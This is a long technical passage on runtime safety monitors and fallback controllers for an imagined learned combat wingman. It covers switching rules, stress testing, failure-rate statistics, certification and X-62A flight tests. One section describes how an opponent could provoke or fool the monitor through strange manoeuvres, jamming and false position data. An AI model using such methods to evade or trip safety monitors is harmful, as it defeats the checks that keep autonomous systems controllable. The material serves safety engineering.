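Persistence rules reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row before a withdrawal. If checks were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the chance of a false withdrawal from 83 per cent to about 0.0002 per cent, and delay a real one by only 0.2 seconds. But neighbouring checks are not independent. If an opponent flies an odd but harmless manoeuvre for two seconds, the score may stay high for all 20 checks.

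If false alarms still make up 0.1 per cent of checks, but each has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, they come in bursts that last ten checks on average.

| Alarms in a row needed | Added delay | False withdrawal, independent checks | False withdrawal, alarms in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 83% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.0002% | 14% |
| 29 | 2.8 s | Practically none | 1% |

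Correlated false alarms come in bursts, so the same number of them falls into fewer engagements. This makes a single-alarm rule look better, but it makes the three-alarm rule almost useless. Engineers therefore cannot find the false-alarm rate for an engagement by multiplying the rates for single checks. Calibrating on whole engagements accounts for the bursts, as long as the calibration includes the persistence rule.

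Requiring consecutive alarms also makes it easier to miss real failures. If each check independently has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous situation, a rule that requires three alarms in a row has a 55 per cent chance of being triggered within five checks, compared with 84 per cent for a rule that requires any three alarms out of five. The second rule allows more false alarms, but they would still be very rare if the checks were independent.

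Requiring two detectors to agree prevents fewer false alarms when their errors have a common cause. If each detector raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of engagements, both will do so together in 1 per cent when their errors are independent, but in up to 10 per cent when both respond to the same stale position data.

The acceptable delay depends on the danger. At a closing speed of 150 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 420 metres in 2.8 seconds, more than twice the margin in the worked example. A monitor for separation or height should therefore act on its first valid reading, with sensor errors already included in the margin. Persistence rules suit a confidence trigger better, where the fallback may still work a second or two later.

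### Switching back

If a monitor switches at 15 per cent in both directions, it can change controllers several times a second when the estimate moves between 14 and 16 per cent. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out the mechanisms that move the control surfaces. In a fight, it could also make the aircraft an easy target, because the aircraft may fly almost straight if the policy keeps rolling left to attack while the fallback rolls right to leave.

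One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for leaving and returning. The wingman might start its fallback at 15 per cent and consider returning only below 8. Another is a dwell time, a minimum period before the next switch. Switching can make an aircraft unstable even when each controller is stable on its own, because each switch disturbs the motion and the next may come before the new controller has settled it. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor therefore waits until the safe controller has stabilised the system before returning control.

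*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum wait. Leaving aside outside disturbances, suppose that t steps after a switch any deviation is at most κ × ρᵗ times its original size. Here κ allows for a temporary increase, and ρ, which is less than 1, describes how quickly the controller reduces the deviation. The wait τ has to be long enough for the deviation to end up smaller than it began:

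τ > log κ ÷ log(1 ÷ ρ)

If κ is 4 and ρ is 0.9, τ must exceed 13.2 steps, so the controller has to stay active for at least 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten steps a second. This keeps the motion bounded but does not establish whether switching back is good tactics. The dwell time must never stop ground or mid-air collision avoidance from taking over.

Latching goes further by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or permission from a human. Auto GCAS latches only briefly, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground and then returning control to the pilot.

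Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish between recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as possible, and reversionary controllers, which take over and finish the task in a simpler way. The wingman's collision avoidance is a recovery controller, while its withdrawal tactic is closer to a reversionary one. Stopping a withdrawal halfway could be the worst choice, because a wingman that turns away for two seconds and then turns back has lost its attacking position without escaping.

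Under the wingman's approval, only the supervisor can cancel the withdrawal. A better confidence score is not enough reason to return, since it may have improved only because the wingman left the fight, and the same opponent may repeat the manoeuvre that caused the alarm. The supervisor needs to know what triggered the fallback. If the cause was old position data, ten seconds of fresh data is good evidence that the problem has gone. Waiting does not help if the cause was an unfamiliar manoeuvre, and a second withdrawal in the same engagement would then be a good reason to keep the wingman out.

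### Learned switching logic

Engineers can also train the switch. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) trained one for a simulated six-rotor drone. A conventional autopilot flew the drone along a planned path, in random winds that pushed it out of its permitted area in about a quarter of flights. The switch could end the flight by turning off the rotors and opening a parachute. It received a penalty of 1 if the drone left the area and a penalty of α for opening the parachute. A larger α made the switch less likely to open the parachute, just as a larger penalty for abandoning the task makes switching less likely in the decision rule above.

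The researchers wanted a switch that people could check, so they used a weighted sum of nine values instead of a neural network. The values were the distance to the boundary in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind speed in the two horizontal directions, and whether a parachute was open.

The first versions of the trained switch opened the parachute in every flight. Reinforcement learning tries random actions, and over the hundreds or thousands of steps in a flight, one of them was very likely to open it. Lazarus and colleagues suspected that the random starting weights also contributed. They solved the problem by first training on flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. The trained switch consistently balanced parachute openings against departures from the area better than that rule did.

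Miller and colleagues trained switches that could also return control. In their simulations, one or more vehicles followed a leader closely. An untrusted controller followed more aggressively, and a safety controller kept a greater distance or stopped accelerating. The switch, a neural network, earned 1 point for every step with the untrusted controller in charge and paid a large penalty for breaking a limit:

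penalty = r ÷ [γⁿ × (1 − γ)]

Here r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With r = 1, γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points, enough to cancel all the reward the switch could earn, even if the violation comes at the end. Miller and colleagues proved that the best possible switch under this reward is safe whenever a safe one exists. But training does not always find the best switch, so the proof does not guarantee that the trained network is safe.

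They compared the trained switch with two baselines that looked ahead along the untrusted controller's path. One used ordinary simulation, and the other, the reachability baseline, computed all the states the vehicle might reach. The table gives the share of time the untrusted controller kept control, averaged over 100 runs with random settings.

| Task | Trained switch | Reachability baseline |
|---|---|---|
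| Cruise control on a straight road | 65% | 20% |
| Turning vehicle | 57% | 7% |
| Turning vehicle with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among ground obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 47% | 54% |

Neither method broke a limit in these runs, though 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. In separate tests of the cruise-control task, the simulation baseline broke the limit in two of three variations and the reachability baseline broke it in one, while the trained switch broke it in none. In three variations of the aircraft task, the untrusted controller was in control 86 to 89 per cent of the time under the trained switch and about 65 per cent under either baseline. The trained switch took under 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 180 to 375 milliseconds for the baselines.

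These results show that a trained switch can interrupt less often without an obvious loss of safety, but the comparison has limits. In the aircraft task, the baselines checked whether the untrusted controller would break a limit, not whether the safety controller could still recover, so a hand-designed switch that checked for recovery might have done better. The untrusted controllers were also hand-written, the leader flew a fixed circular or elliptical path, and no opponent tried to fool the switch.

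A neural network that decides when to switch can also have weaknesses. For the wingman, a safer arrangement would let a trained switch start the fallback early but never overrule the simple monitors for height, separation and boundaries.

### How an opponent could provoke the fallback

An opponent who understands the monitor can exploit it. Accelerating towards the wingman shrinks the separation margin and makes the filter steer the wingman away from its attack. Flying strangely can raise the unfamiliarity score without creating danger. Jamming can make position data older than the half second that the confidence envelope allows.

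An opponent can remove the wingman from the fight by triggering a latched fallback once, or wear the wingman down by repeatedly triggering one that is not latched. Hysteresis and a dwell time reduce how often the wingman can switch, and the supervisor can limit the damage from a single switch by deciding when to release the latch.

Comparing risks gives some protection, because a strange manoeuvre should not trigger a withdrawal unless it raises the policy's risk above the threshold. This works only if the monitor estimates that risk separately and does not treat unfamiliarity as proof of danger. A good fallback also gives the opponent less to gain from provoking a withdrawal. If the policy would lose 8 per cent of its engagements, a forced withdrawal raises the average penalty from 8 to 15 in the neutral case. If the fallback's risk were 3 per cent instead of 10, the penalty would stay at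 8 and the opponent would gain nothing.

A graded response can further reduce the harm from unnecessary withdrawals. At the first sign of low confidence, the wingman could warn the supervisor and stop taking new shots. If the risk kept rising, it could switch to a cautious controller that protects its tail, and withdraw only if that controller also seemed likely to lose. Each extra stage needs its own approval and adds delay, so the monitor should be able to skip straight to the withdrawal. Limiting returns to the fight is a better defence than limiting withdrawals, because an opponent could use up the allowed withdrawals and then attack the real weak spot.

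Attacks on the sensors are harder to handle because they can corrupt the comparison itself. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines whether a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition when an attacker alters the measurements. The paper concerns learned control of radio networks, but the question applies equally to aircraft. If a false position report makes a distant opponent appear close, even a correctly designed switching rule will give the wrong result.

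The monitor can check whether readings are plausible and compare sources that an opponent would struggle to deceive at the same time, such as radar on the wingman and a position report from the supervisor's aircraft. It also needs a rule for what to do when readings fail these checks. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, which is reasonable with a pilot at the controls. The wingman has no pilot aboard, so its designers may prefer to have it withdraw using only the sensors that still work. A jammer could then force the wingman to withdraw, but if the policy stayed in control, it would be acting on data that the monitor had already rejected.

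## Testing the fallback by analysis and simulation

A monitor and a fallback can each work as designed and still fail together, for example when the monitor triggers the fallback in a position that the fallback's designers never considered. Engineers can find many such failures by analysis before they simulate anything. They can then use simulation to measure how often the system fails under the opponents and faults they include.

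### The Have Leash hazard analysis

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues carried out a hazard analysis of a neural network under run time assurance, which they describe as the first study of its kind. They analyzed Have Leash, a hypothetical test in which the network flies a wingman to join a crewed lead aircraft in formation. A safety pilot aboard the wingman backs up the filter and the safety trips, and can take over at any time.

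Systems theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. It can therefore find accidents in which every part works, such as one caused by a program sending a speed in feet per second to another that uses knots.

The analysis starts with the losses that the people responsible consider unacceptable. Hobbs and colleagues list five: injury or death, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, entry into prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They trace these to six hazards, including flying too close to another aircraft, losing control, and losing the test data. Lost data is a hazard because the team would have to repeat the flight, which would expose the pilots to further risk.

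The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Inside the wingman, commands take this route:

1. The network proposes pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands.
2. The filter passes them on, or changes them as little as safety allows.
3. A control selector sends the aircraft either the filter's commands or the safety pilot's.
4. The safety trips set the selector. They switch it to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds a limit or when the pilot asks for control.

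The network, the filter and the safety trips all receive the same position reports, so one wrong report can cause errors in all three. The safety pilot can also look out of the window, which provides an independent check on the instruments.

For each signal in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could cause a hazard. The sender may give a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, fail to give a necessary one, give one too early or too late, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon. The analysts then look for possible causes and write requirements to prevent them. The table gives some of their results in simplified form.

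| Sender | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Commands a turn that brings the aircraft too close together | The lead's position report is wrong | Compare reports with recent history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
| Filter | Corrects a command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of each time slot |
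| Filter | Sends no correction | Someone switches it back on when the aircraft are already too close | Check the separation and warn the crew before restarting |
| Safety trips | Disconnect the network when it has broken no limit | Sensor noise near a limit | Make the network and the filter stay inside the limits despite noise |
| Safety pilot | Takes over too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the lead | End the test if either lasts too long |
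| Safety pilot | Takes over too early | Poor knowledge of the system's limits | Cover the limits in every pre-flight briefing |
| Safety pilot | Gives an unsafe command | Physical stress from manoeuvres that were within limits | Check the pilot's health before flight, and end the test early if impairment seems likely |

The analysis also led the team to add signals that alert the crew to faults in the network, and a check that the wingman starts far enough from the boundary and the lead for the filter to protect it. The team also realized that the filter has to work inside the limits of the safety trips, with enough margin that the trips seldom end a test unnecessarily. They did not specify how large that margin should be.

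Some of this does not carry over to combat. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the lead flies pre-planned manoeuvres and that nobody interferes. Many of their requirements also rely on the safety pilot. For instance, the selector gives the pilot control if the filter sends no signal. The imagined wingman has nobody aboard, so its designers need an automatic response wherever a requirement relies on the pilot.

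The four kinds of unsafe command apply to the wingman's confidence monitor. The monitor could trigger a withdrawal from a winning position because the opponent flew strangely. It could fail to trigger the fallback while the opponent led the policy into a trap, much as KataGo's estimate of its chances stayed high. It could trigger the fallback too late for it to work, or end it before the wingman has escaped. Engineers should simulate all these cases.

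### Four questions for a test

Hobbs and colleagues left the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms for designers to set later. Measuring those rates is part of a test programme that has to answer four questions:

- Does the monitor detect when the aircraft leaves the confidence envelope?
- How often does it raise an alarm when nothing is wrong?
- Does the fallback work from the states in which the switch happens?
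- Does the whole chain, from sensor reading to manoeuvre, work in time?

Each question needs different simulated runs. Engineers test detection by pushing the wingman out of its envelope. A scripted controller helps because it can fly to a chosen limit on command, whereas a good policy might rarely reach it. The Have Leash plan includes such tests of the filter. To count false alarms, engineers run complete engagements inside the envelope. They test the fallback by starting runs from states recorded when the monitor switched. To test timing, they run the actual software on the type of computer the aircraft carries, since a desktop machine may be faster.

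If the monitor detects 95 per cent of departures from the envelope and the fallback then succeeds in 90 per cent of cases, the chain handles

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent

of departures. Out of 1,000, the monitor misses 50 and the fallback fails in 95. A perfect monitor would raise the total only to 90 per cent, while a perfect fallback would raise it to 95 per cent, so the team should work on the fallback first.

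The 90 per cent success rate must be measured from the states in which the monitor switches to the fallback. A fallback might succeed in 90 per cent of runs when it starts at the moment of departure, but in only 75 per cent when it starts two seconds later. If the monitor takes two seconds to switch, the monitor and fallback together would handle 71 per cent of departures.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. A monitor that triggered the fallback in every engagement would detect every departure, but the wingman would never finish a fight. Engineers therefore need to report the false-alarm rate for whole engagements alongside the share of departures handled.

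The fallback can start too late even when every component meets its own specification. For example, a fallback may work only if it starts within five seconds of the departure. The position data may be 0.5 seconds old, the detector takes an average of 1.3 seconds to raise its first alarm, a persistence rule adds 2.8 seconds, and the switch itself takes 0.1 seconds. The total is 4.7 seconds, which is within the limit, but if the first alarm takes 2 seconds, the total rises to 5.4 seconds and the fallback starts too late. Engineers should therefore measure the total delay in each run, and look at the slowest runs as well as the average.

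These measurements do not show whether the monitor and fallback improve results. The policy may survive some departures that the monitor misses, and it may lose inside the envelope. Engineers can check the overall effect by simulating each engagement twice from the same starting conditions, once with the monitor on and once with it off, and comparing the number of friendly aircraft lost.

### Searching for rare failures

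Random simulation is a slow way to study rare failures. To estimate a failure rate p with a relative error e, engineers need about

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)

runs. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, an error of 10 per cent requires about 100,000 runs. An error of 1 per cent requires about 10 million, the figure that *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) also gives.

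**Adaptive stress testing** uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers used it on ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing the system. The FAA supplied prototypes, and the researchers searched simulated encounters involving two and three aircraft for likely near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the development team. ACAS X has since become an accepted international standard.

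*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In its set-up, the learning program controls the random parts of the simulation, such as sensor errors and pilots' responses, by choosing the seeds for the random number generators. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of what happened, and a run that ends without a near collision receives an infinite penalty. The run with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable path to a near collision.

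For example, one path to failure might need three events that each have a 10 per cent chance, and another might need two that each have a 1 per cent chance. The log-probabilities sum to 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 for the first path and 2 × ln 0.01 = −9.2 for the second, so the search ranks the first path higher, as it is ten times as likely.

The ACAS X team also used a differential version of the method to compare the new system with TCAS. A similar search could look for engagements that the wingman would survive under the policy alone but would lose when the fallback takes over. It could also compare two versions of the software.

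**Importance sampling** estimates how often failures occur. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then correct for having done so. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the simulation, each failure in that situation counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

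Assume that the opponent dives steeply just after passing the wingman in one engagement in 1,000, and that the wingman then loses half the time. The failure rate from this cause is 0.05 per cent. In 10,000 ordinary runs, engineers would see about five such failures, which gives a relative error of about 45 per cent. If they make the dive happen in half the runs, they see about 2,500 failures, each with a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

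2,500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 per cent

with a relative error below 2 per cent.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the altered simulation leaves out a kind of failure. If the wingman also loses whenever the opponent climbs at it from directly below, and this happens once in 2,000 engagements, the true rate is 0.1 per cent. But a simulation that never includes that approach still gives an estimate of 0.05 per cent, with the same small calculated error. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) stresses that an efficient simulation often has to cover several kinds of failure, and that a program that only maximises reward can settle on one.

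Newer methods learn which situations to make more common. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method that adjusts the probabilities of events according to the system's current state. On four test systems, it gave more accurate estimates than ordinary random simulation or existing importance sampling. If each run takes a lot of computation, engineers can fit a fast statistical model to a small number of runs and sample with that model instead, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes for aviation.

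Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling both require the probability of each event. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from records for wind or sensor noise but not for an enemy pilot's actions, so the wingman's failure rate holds only for the opponent they assumed. According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), failure estimates and stress tests may not cover every scenario, so they do not guarantee performance even in civil airspace.

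### Opponents trained against the whole system

Searching for the most likely failure makes sense when the cause is weather or a faulty sensor, but an opponent will look for the most damaging failure. Engineers can imitate this by training test opponents against a frozen copy of the wingman's software, as researchers did with Go programs.

The frozen copy should include the policy, the monitor and the fallback together. An opponent trained against the policy alone may win through a trap that the monitor would have detected in time, which makes the system look worse than it is. That opponent also never encounters the fallback and so never learns to attack it, which leads the test to overrate the system.

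It would make sense to train at least three opponents with different goals:

- to shoot the wingman down before the monitor raises an alarm
- to make the wingman withdraw from a fight it would have won
- to trigger the fallback and shoot the wingman down during the withdrawal

A single opponent rewarded for all three would probably concentrate on the easiest. The opponents' rewards also need penalties for breaking the range rules, and their simulated aircraft need realistic limits. Otherwise, the opponents may win in ways that no real pilot could copy.

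These opponents can reveal weaknesses that averages hide. In the next example, the chain still handles 85.5 per cent of departures overall.

| Kind of departure | Share of departures | Detected | Fallback then succeeds | Handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| Difficult | 10% | 59% | 45% | 27% |

An opponent trained to cause only difficult departures reduces the share of departures that the fallback handles from 85.5 to 27 per cent. Engineers should report the lower figure separately instead of averaging it with the other results. They should also state how long they trained the opponent and what it could observe.

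Testers also need to withhold some conditions from the developers. Even an honest team that sees every test can adjust its thresholds to pass those tests without improving the system elsewhere. Similarly, retraining the Go programs made them resist the known attacks but not new variants. For the wingman, an independent team could withhold some starting positions, a type of sensor fault, an unusual range shape and at least one trained opponent. Some of these conditions should lie inside the envelope, where the policy should cope without an alarm, and others outside it, where the monitor should respond.

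When the wingman fails a withheld test, the developers need the details to fix the fault. Once they have those details, the test condition is no longer withheld, and the testers have to replace it.

### How many failure-free trials are needed

If a system fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

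n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the system has to pass 2,995 trials. A useful approximation is 3 ÷ p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

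The smaller numbers of trials are useful for testing parts of the chain. If the monitor catches 59 independent departures in a row, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. If the fallback succeeds 29 times in a row, the team can be equally confident that it fails less than 1 time in 10.

At five minutes each, 2,995 engagements total about 250 hours, which is easy to simulate. Flying them would take 599 flights at five engagements per flight. Hobbs and colleagues mention that traditional testing of an autonomous control system might take hundreds of billions of hours, but they cite a study of how many miles of driving would be enough to test driverless cars. The number of trials an aircraft needs depends on the failure rate its users will accept.

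A good system can also fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, the system still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. The team can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the number of trials to about 4,740. It has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts, because adding trials each time a failure appears raises the chance of passing a bad system above 5 per cent.

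The earlier chain would probably not pass. If the wingman leaves its envelope in one engagement in 100 and the chain handles 85.5 per cent of those departures, an unhandled departure will occur in 1.45 of every 1,000 engagements. If each of these counts as a failure, the chance of completing 2,995 engagements without a failure is 1.3 per cent.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Tests of a combat aircraft can violate both assumptions.

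**Similar trials** contain less information than their number suggests. If a team runs 100 starting positions 30 times each with tiny changes, and every run from the same position has the same result, it has 100 independent trials instead of 3,000. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per cent, not 0.1. Real runs are usually only partly alike. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

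n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of runs per starting position and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 3,000 runs, m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is about 440 and the bound is about 0.7 per cent. Runs without failures cannot reveal ρ because all the results are the same, so the team has to estimate it from something else, such as how close each run came to failing.

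An adaptive opponent who finds a weak spot will exploit it, which changes how often each situation arises, so the failure rate measured in testing no longer applies. If ordinary opponents reach that weak spot once in 10,000 engagements, 2,995 trials against them have a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

Simulator error limits how low a failure rate simulation can establish. Suppose a simulated test with no failures shows that the failure rate in the simulator is at most 0.1 per cent. If the simulator also shows a success in up to 1 in 200 engagements that would fail in reality, the real failure rate could be as high as 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 per cent. Further simulation reduces only the 0.1. To reduce the 0.5, engineers have to compare the simulator with real flights. If 299 independent flights match their simulations, the rate of such errors is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but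 that limit is still ten times the target failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

A software update resets the trial count for whatever it changes. A retrained policy is a new system and needs another 2,995 trials. Changing the computer can also affect the results. Pope and colleagues found that tiny differences between graphics processors changed who won. Frequent updates make a lucky pass more likely if the team keeps the first version that passes. If it tests 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 engagements and each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. A second test under withheld conditions would help to expose lucky passes.

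The calculation is still worth doing because it shows when a test is much too small and gives the best result that a set of failure-free trials could support if every assumption held.

### Military test guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends many of these methods for military systems. The guidebook is not binding, and its descriptions of the methods set no required failure rates or numbers of trials, so each programme has to choose its own.

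One recommended method is boundary testing, an automated search for conditions in which a small change makes a large difference to the result. For the wingman, the search could find a height at which the fallback's success rate suddenly drops. It can cover a large range of conditions in simulation and identify the few that most need a flight test. The guidebook notes that the method depends on a representative simulator.

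Another method is failure path testing. Testers deliberately supply invalid inputs, overload the computer or cut a network connection, then check that the system recovers or switches to a fallback in a controlled way. They repeat the tests after each code change. This method suits faults like those in the Have Leash analysis, but testers cannot map every path to failure in a complex system.

The Department of Defense also recommends run time assurance, partly because it lets testers try more aggressive behaviour without losing the vehicle. Its guidebook lists several drawbacks, including extra verification work and the difficulty of defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time.

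The guidebook also describes task-based certification, which approves a system for one task at a time, much as pilots earn qualifications during training. Testers could approve the wingman to hold formation and stay within the range before approving its policy for combat. They could withhold approval for any task in which the monitor or fallback had not yet performed well enough. This fits Search's proposal to rate small tasks separately, and it allows some use of the aircraft while evidence about combat is still limited.

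Other documents cover related topics. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy and procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing of a wider group of systems. The department acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the necessary tools are still emerging. Directive 3000.09 adds a requirement to test weapons against adaptive opponents, which civil guidance does not need.

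### Civil standards for machine learning and run time assurance

An air force can set its own rules for military aircraft, but civil regulators are more cautious about what a learned component may do. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware an assurance level from A to E according to how serious its failure could be. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items and were trained by offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before use. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly a fighter would probably fail both conditions.

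The FAA works case by case. Its first example is a small level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot decides whether to follow. The FAA also intends to start with networks that do not change after deployment, which would include the wingman's policy if it did not learn in flight.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain why ordinary software tests are not enough for neural networks. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. EASA expects evidence from independent datasets that reflect the conditions of use, measurable limits on how performance may change with new data, and robustness tests. If the computer or software platform that runs the network changes, the developer has to work out which evidence still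 applies. These expectations match the need for withheld tests and retesting after updates.

The main joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. Committee slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a separate analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning.

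EASA has begun to address that gap. In June 2026, it released a proposed concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. Binding rules will take longer. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes plans for a second in 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving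 towards such requirements.

ASTM International's civil standard F3269 covers run time assurance for aircraft functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. It puts most of the burden of proof on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. This could make a learned policy easier to approve, but EASA may still want as much evidence about the policy itself. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the assurance level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system, though developers and regulators are exploring runtime monitors as a way to meet its objectives.

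## Testing the fallback in flight

Simulated tests of a fallback cover only the aircraft, sensors and opponents that engineers have modelled. Flight tests show where those models are wrong, for example about how the aircraft moves in the seconds after it switches to the fallback. But flight tests cost far more than simulated runs and can put people at risk, so test teams start with conditions in which a failure would do little harm and add realism in steps.

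### The order of the steps

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the build-up used in DARPA's ACE programme. Teams tested their agents in software, then with hardware in the loop and against computer-generated aircraft, before testing them in flight. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents, and a crewed F-16 replaced these in September 2023. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers work in stages so that they can examine one problem at a time while holding everything else steady, and that the target in an early flight may exist only as a data file.

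The imagined wingman's software could follow the same order, starting in a crewed test aircraft with a safety pilot aboard.

| Step | What the team must show first | Fallback events to trigger on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the aircraft's computers | The policy, monitor and fallback pass their tests in ordinary simulation | Every kind of alarm and sensor fault, alone and in combination |
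| Real flight, simulated opponent | The slowest switch is fast enough, and the safety pilot can disconnect the software even if it freezes | False alarms, old position data, a lost link, dives towards an artificial floor |
| Real opponent several miles away | Recoveries in flight match the simulated ones within the margins | Withdrawals from an aircraft on an agreed path, gaps in its position reports |
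| Closer engagements | Position errors measured in flight fit inside the separation margin | Withdrawals from worse and worse positions, and from an opponent who tries to provoke them |

Simulating the opponent makes mistakes less dangerous, because a wingman that turns the wrong way while withdrawing isn't turning towards a real aircraft. An artificial floor similarly reduces the danger of losing too much height. The team could set the monitor's ground limit to 15,000 feet, so that a failed recovery would break that limit while the aircraft was still well above the real ground. The team would then have to repeat some tests at lower altitude, because an aircraft handles differently in denser air.

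Engineers can trigger the fallback in two ways. They can feed the monitor a false low confidence score, which tests the switch and the manoeuvre but not the detector. Or they can take the aircraft outside its confidence envelope, for example by increasing the delay in position reports to 0.7 seconds when the limit is 0.5, which tests the detector, switch and manoeuvre together. The opponent's manoeuvres are the only row of the envelope with no written limit. To test that row, the team could ask the opposing pilot to fly in a style that was absent from training and check whether the confidence score drops.

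The closest engagements leave the safety pilot little time to react. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft in the X-62A dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as seems likely, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A pilot could hardly notice and correct a problem in that time, so the separation margin has to be large enough before the aircraft get that close.

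### Attacking the limits on purpose

The best public evidence about a fallback comes from tests of a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues completed 14 test points in five flights, in a campaign where a human pilot tried to violate the filter's limits on g-force, height and position. These limits, rather than low confidence, triggered the fallback.

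Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the command of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × h)

Here h is the safety margin and β sets how late the filter acts. At or beyond the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose β is 2, the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, and the backup commands 1.5 g. When h is 1, the aircraft gets 0.64 g and continues to push over. When h is 0.5, it gets 0.87 g, and when h is 0.1, it gets 1.32 g, which pulls the nose up. The two commands can be mixed because they are values of the same physical quantity, unlike an attack and a withdrawal.

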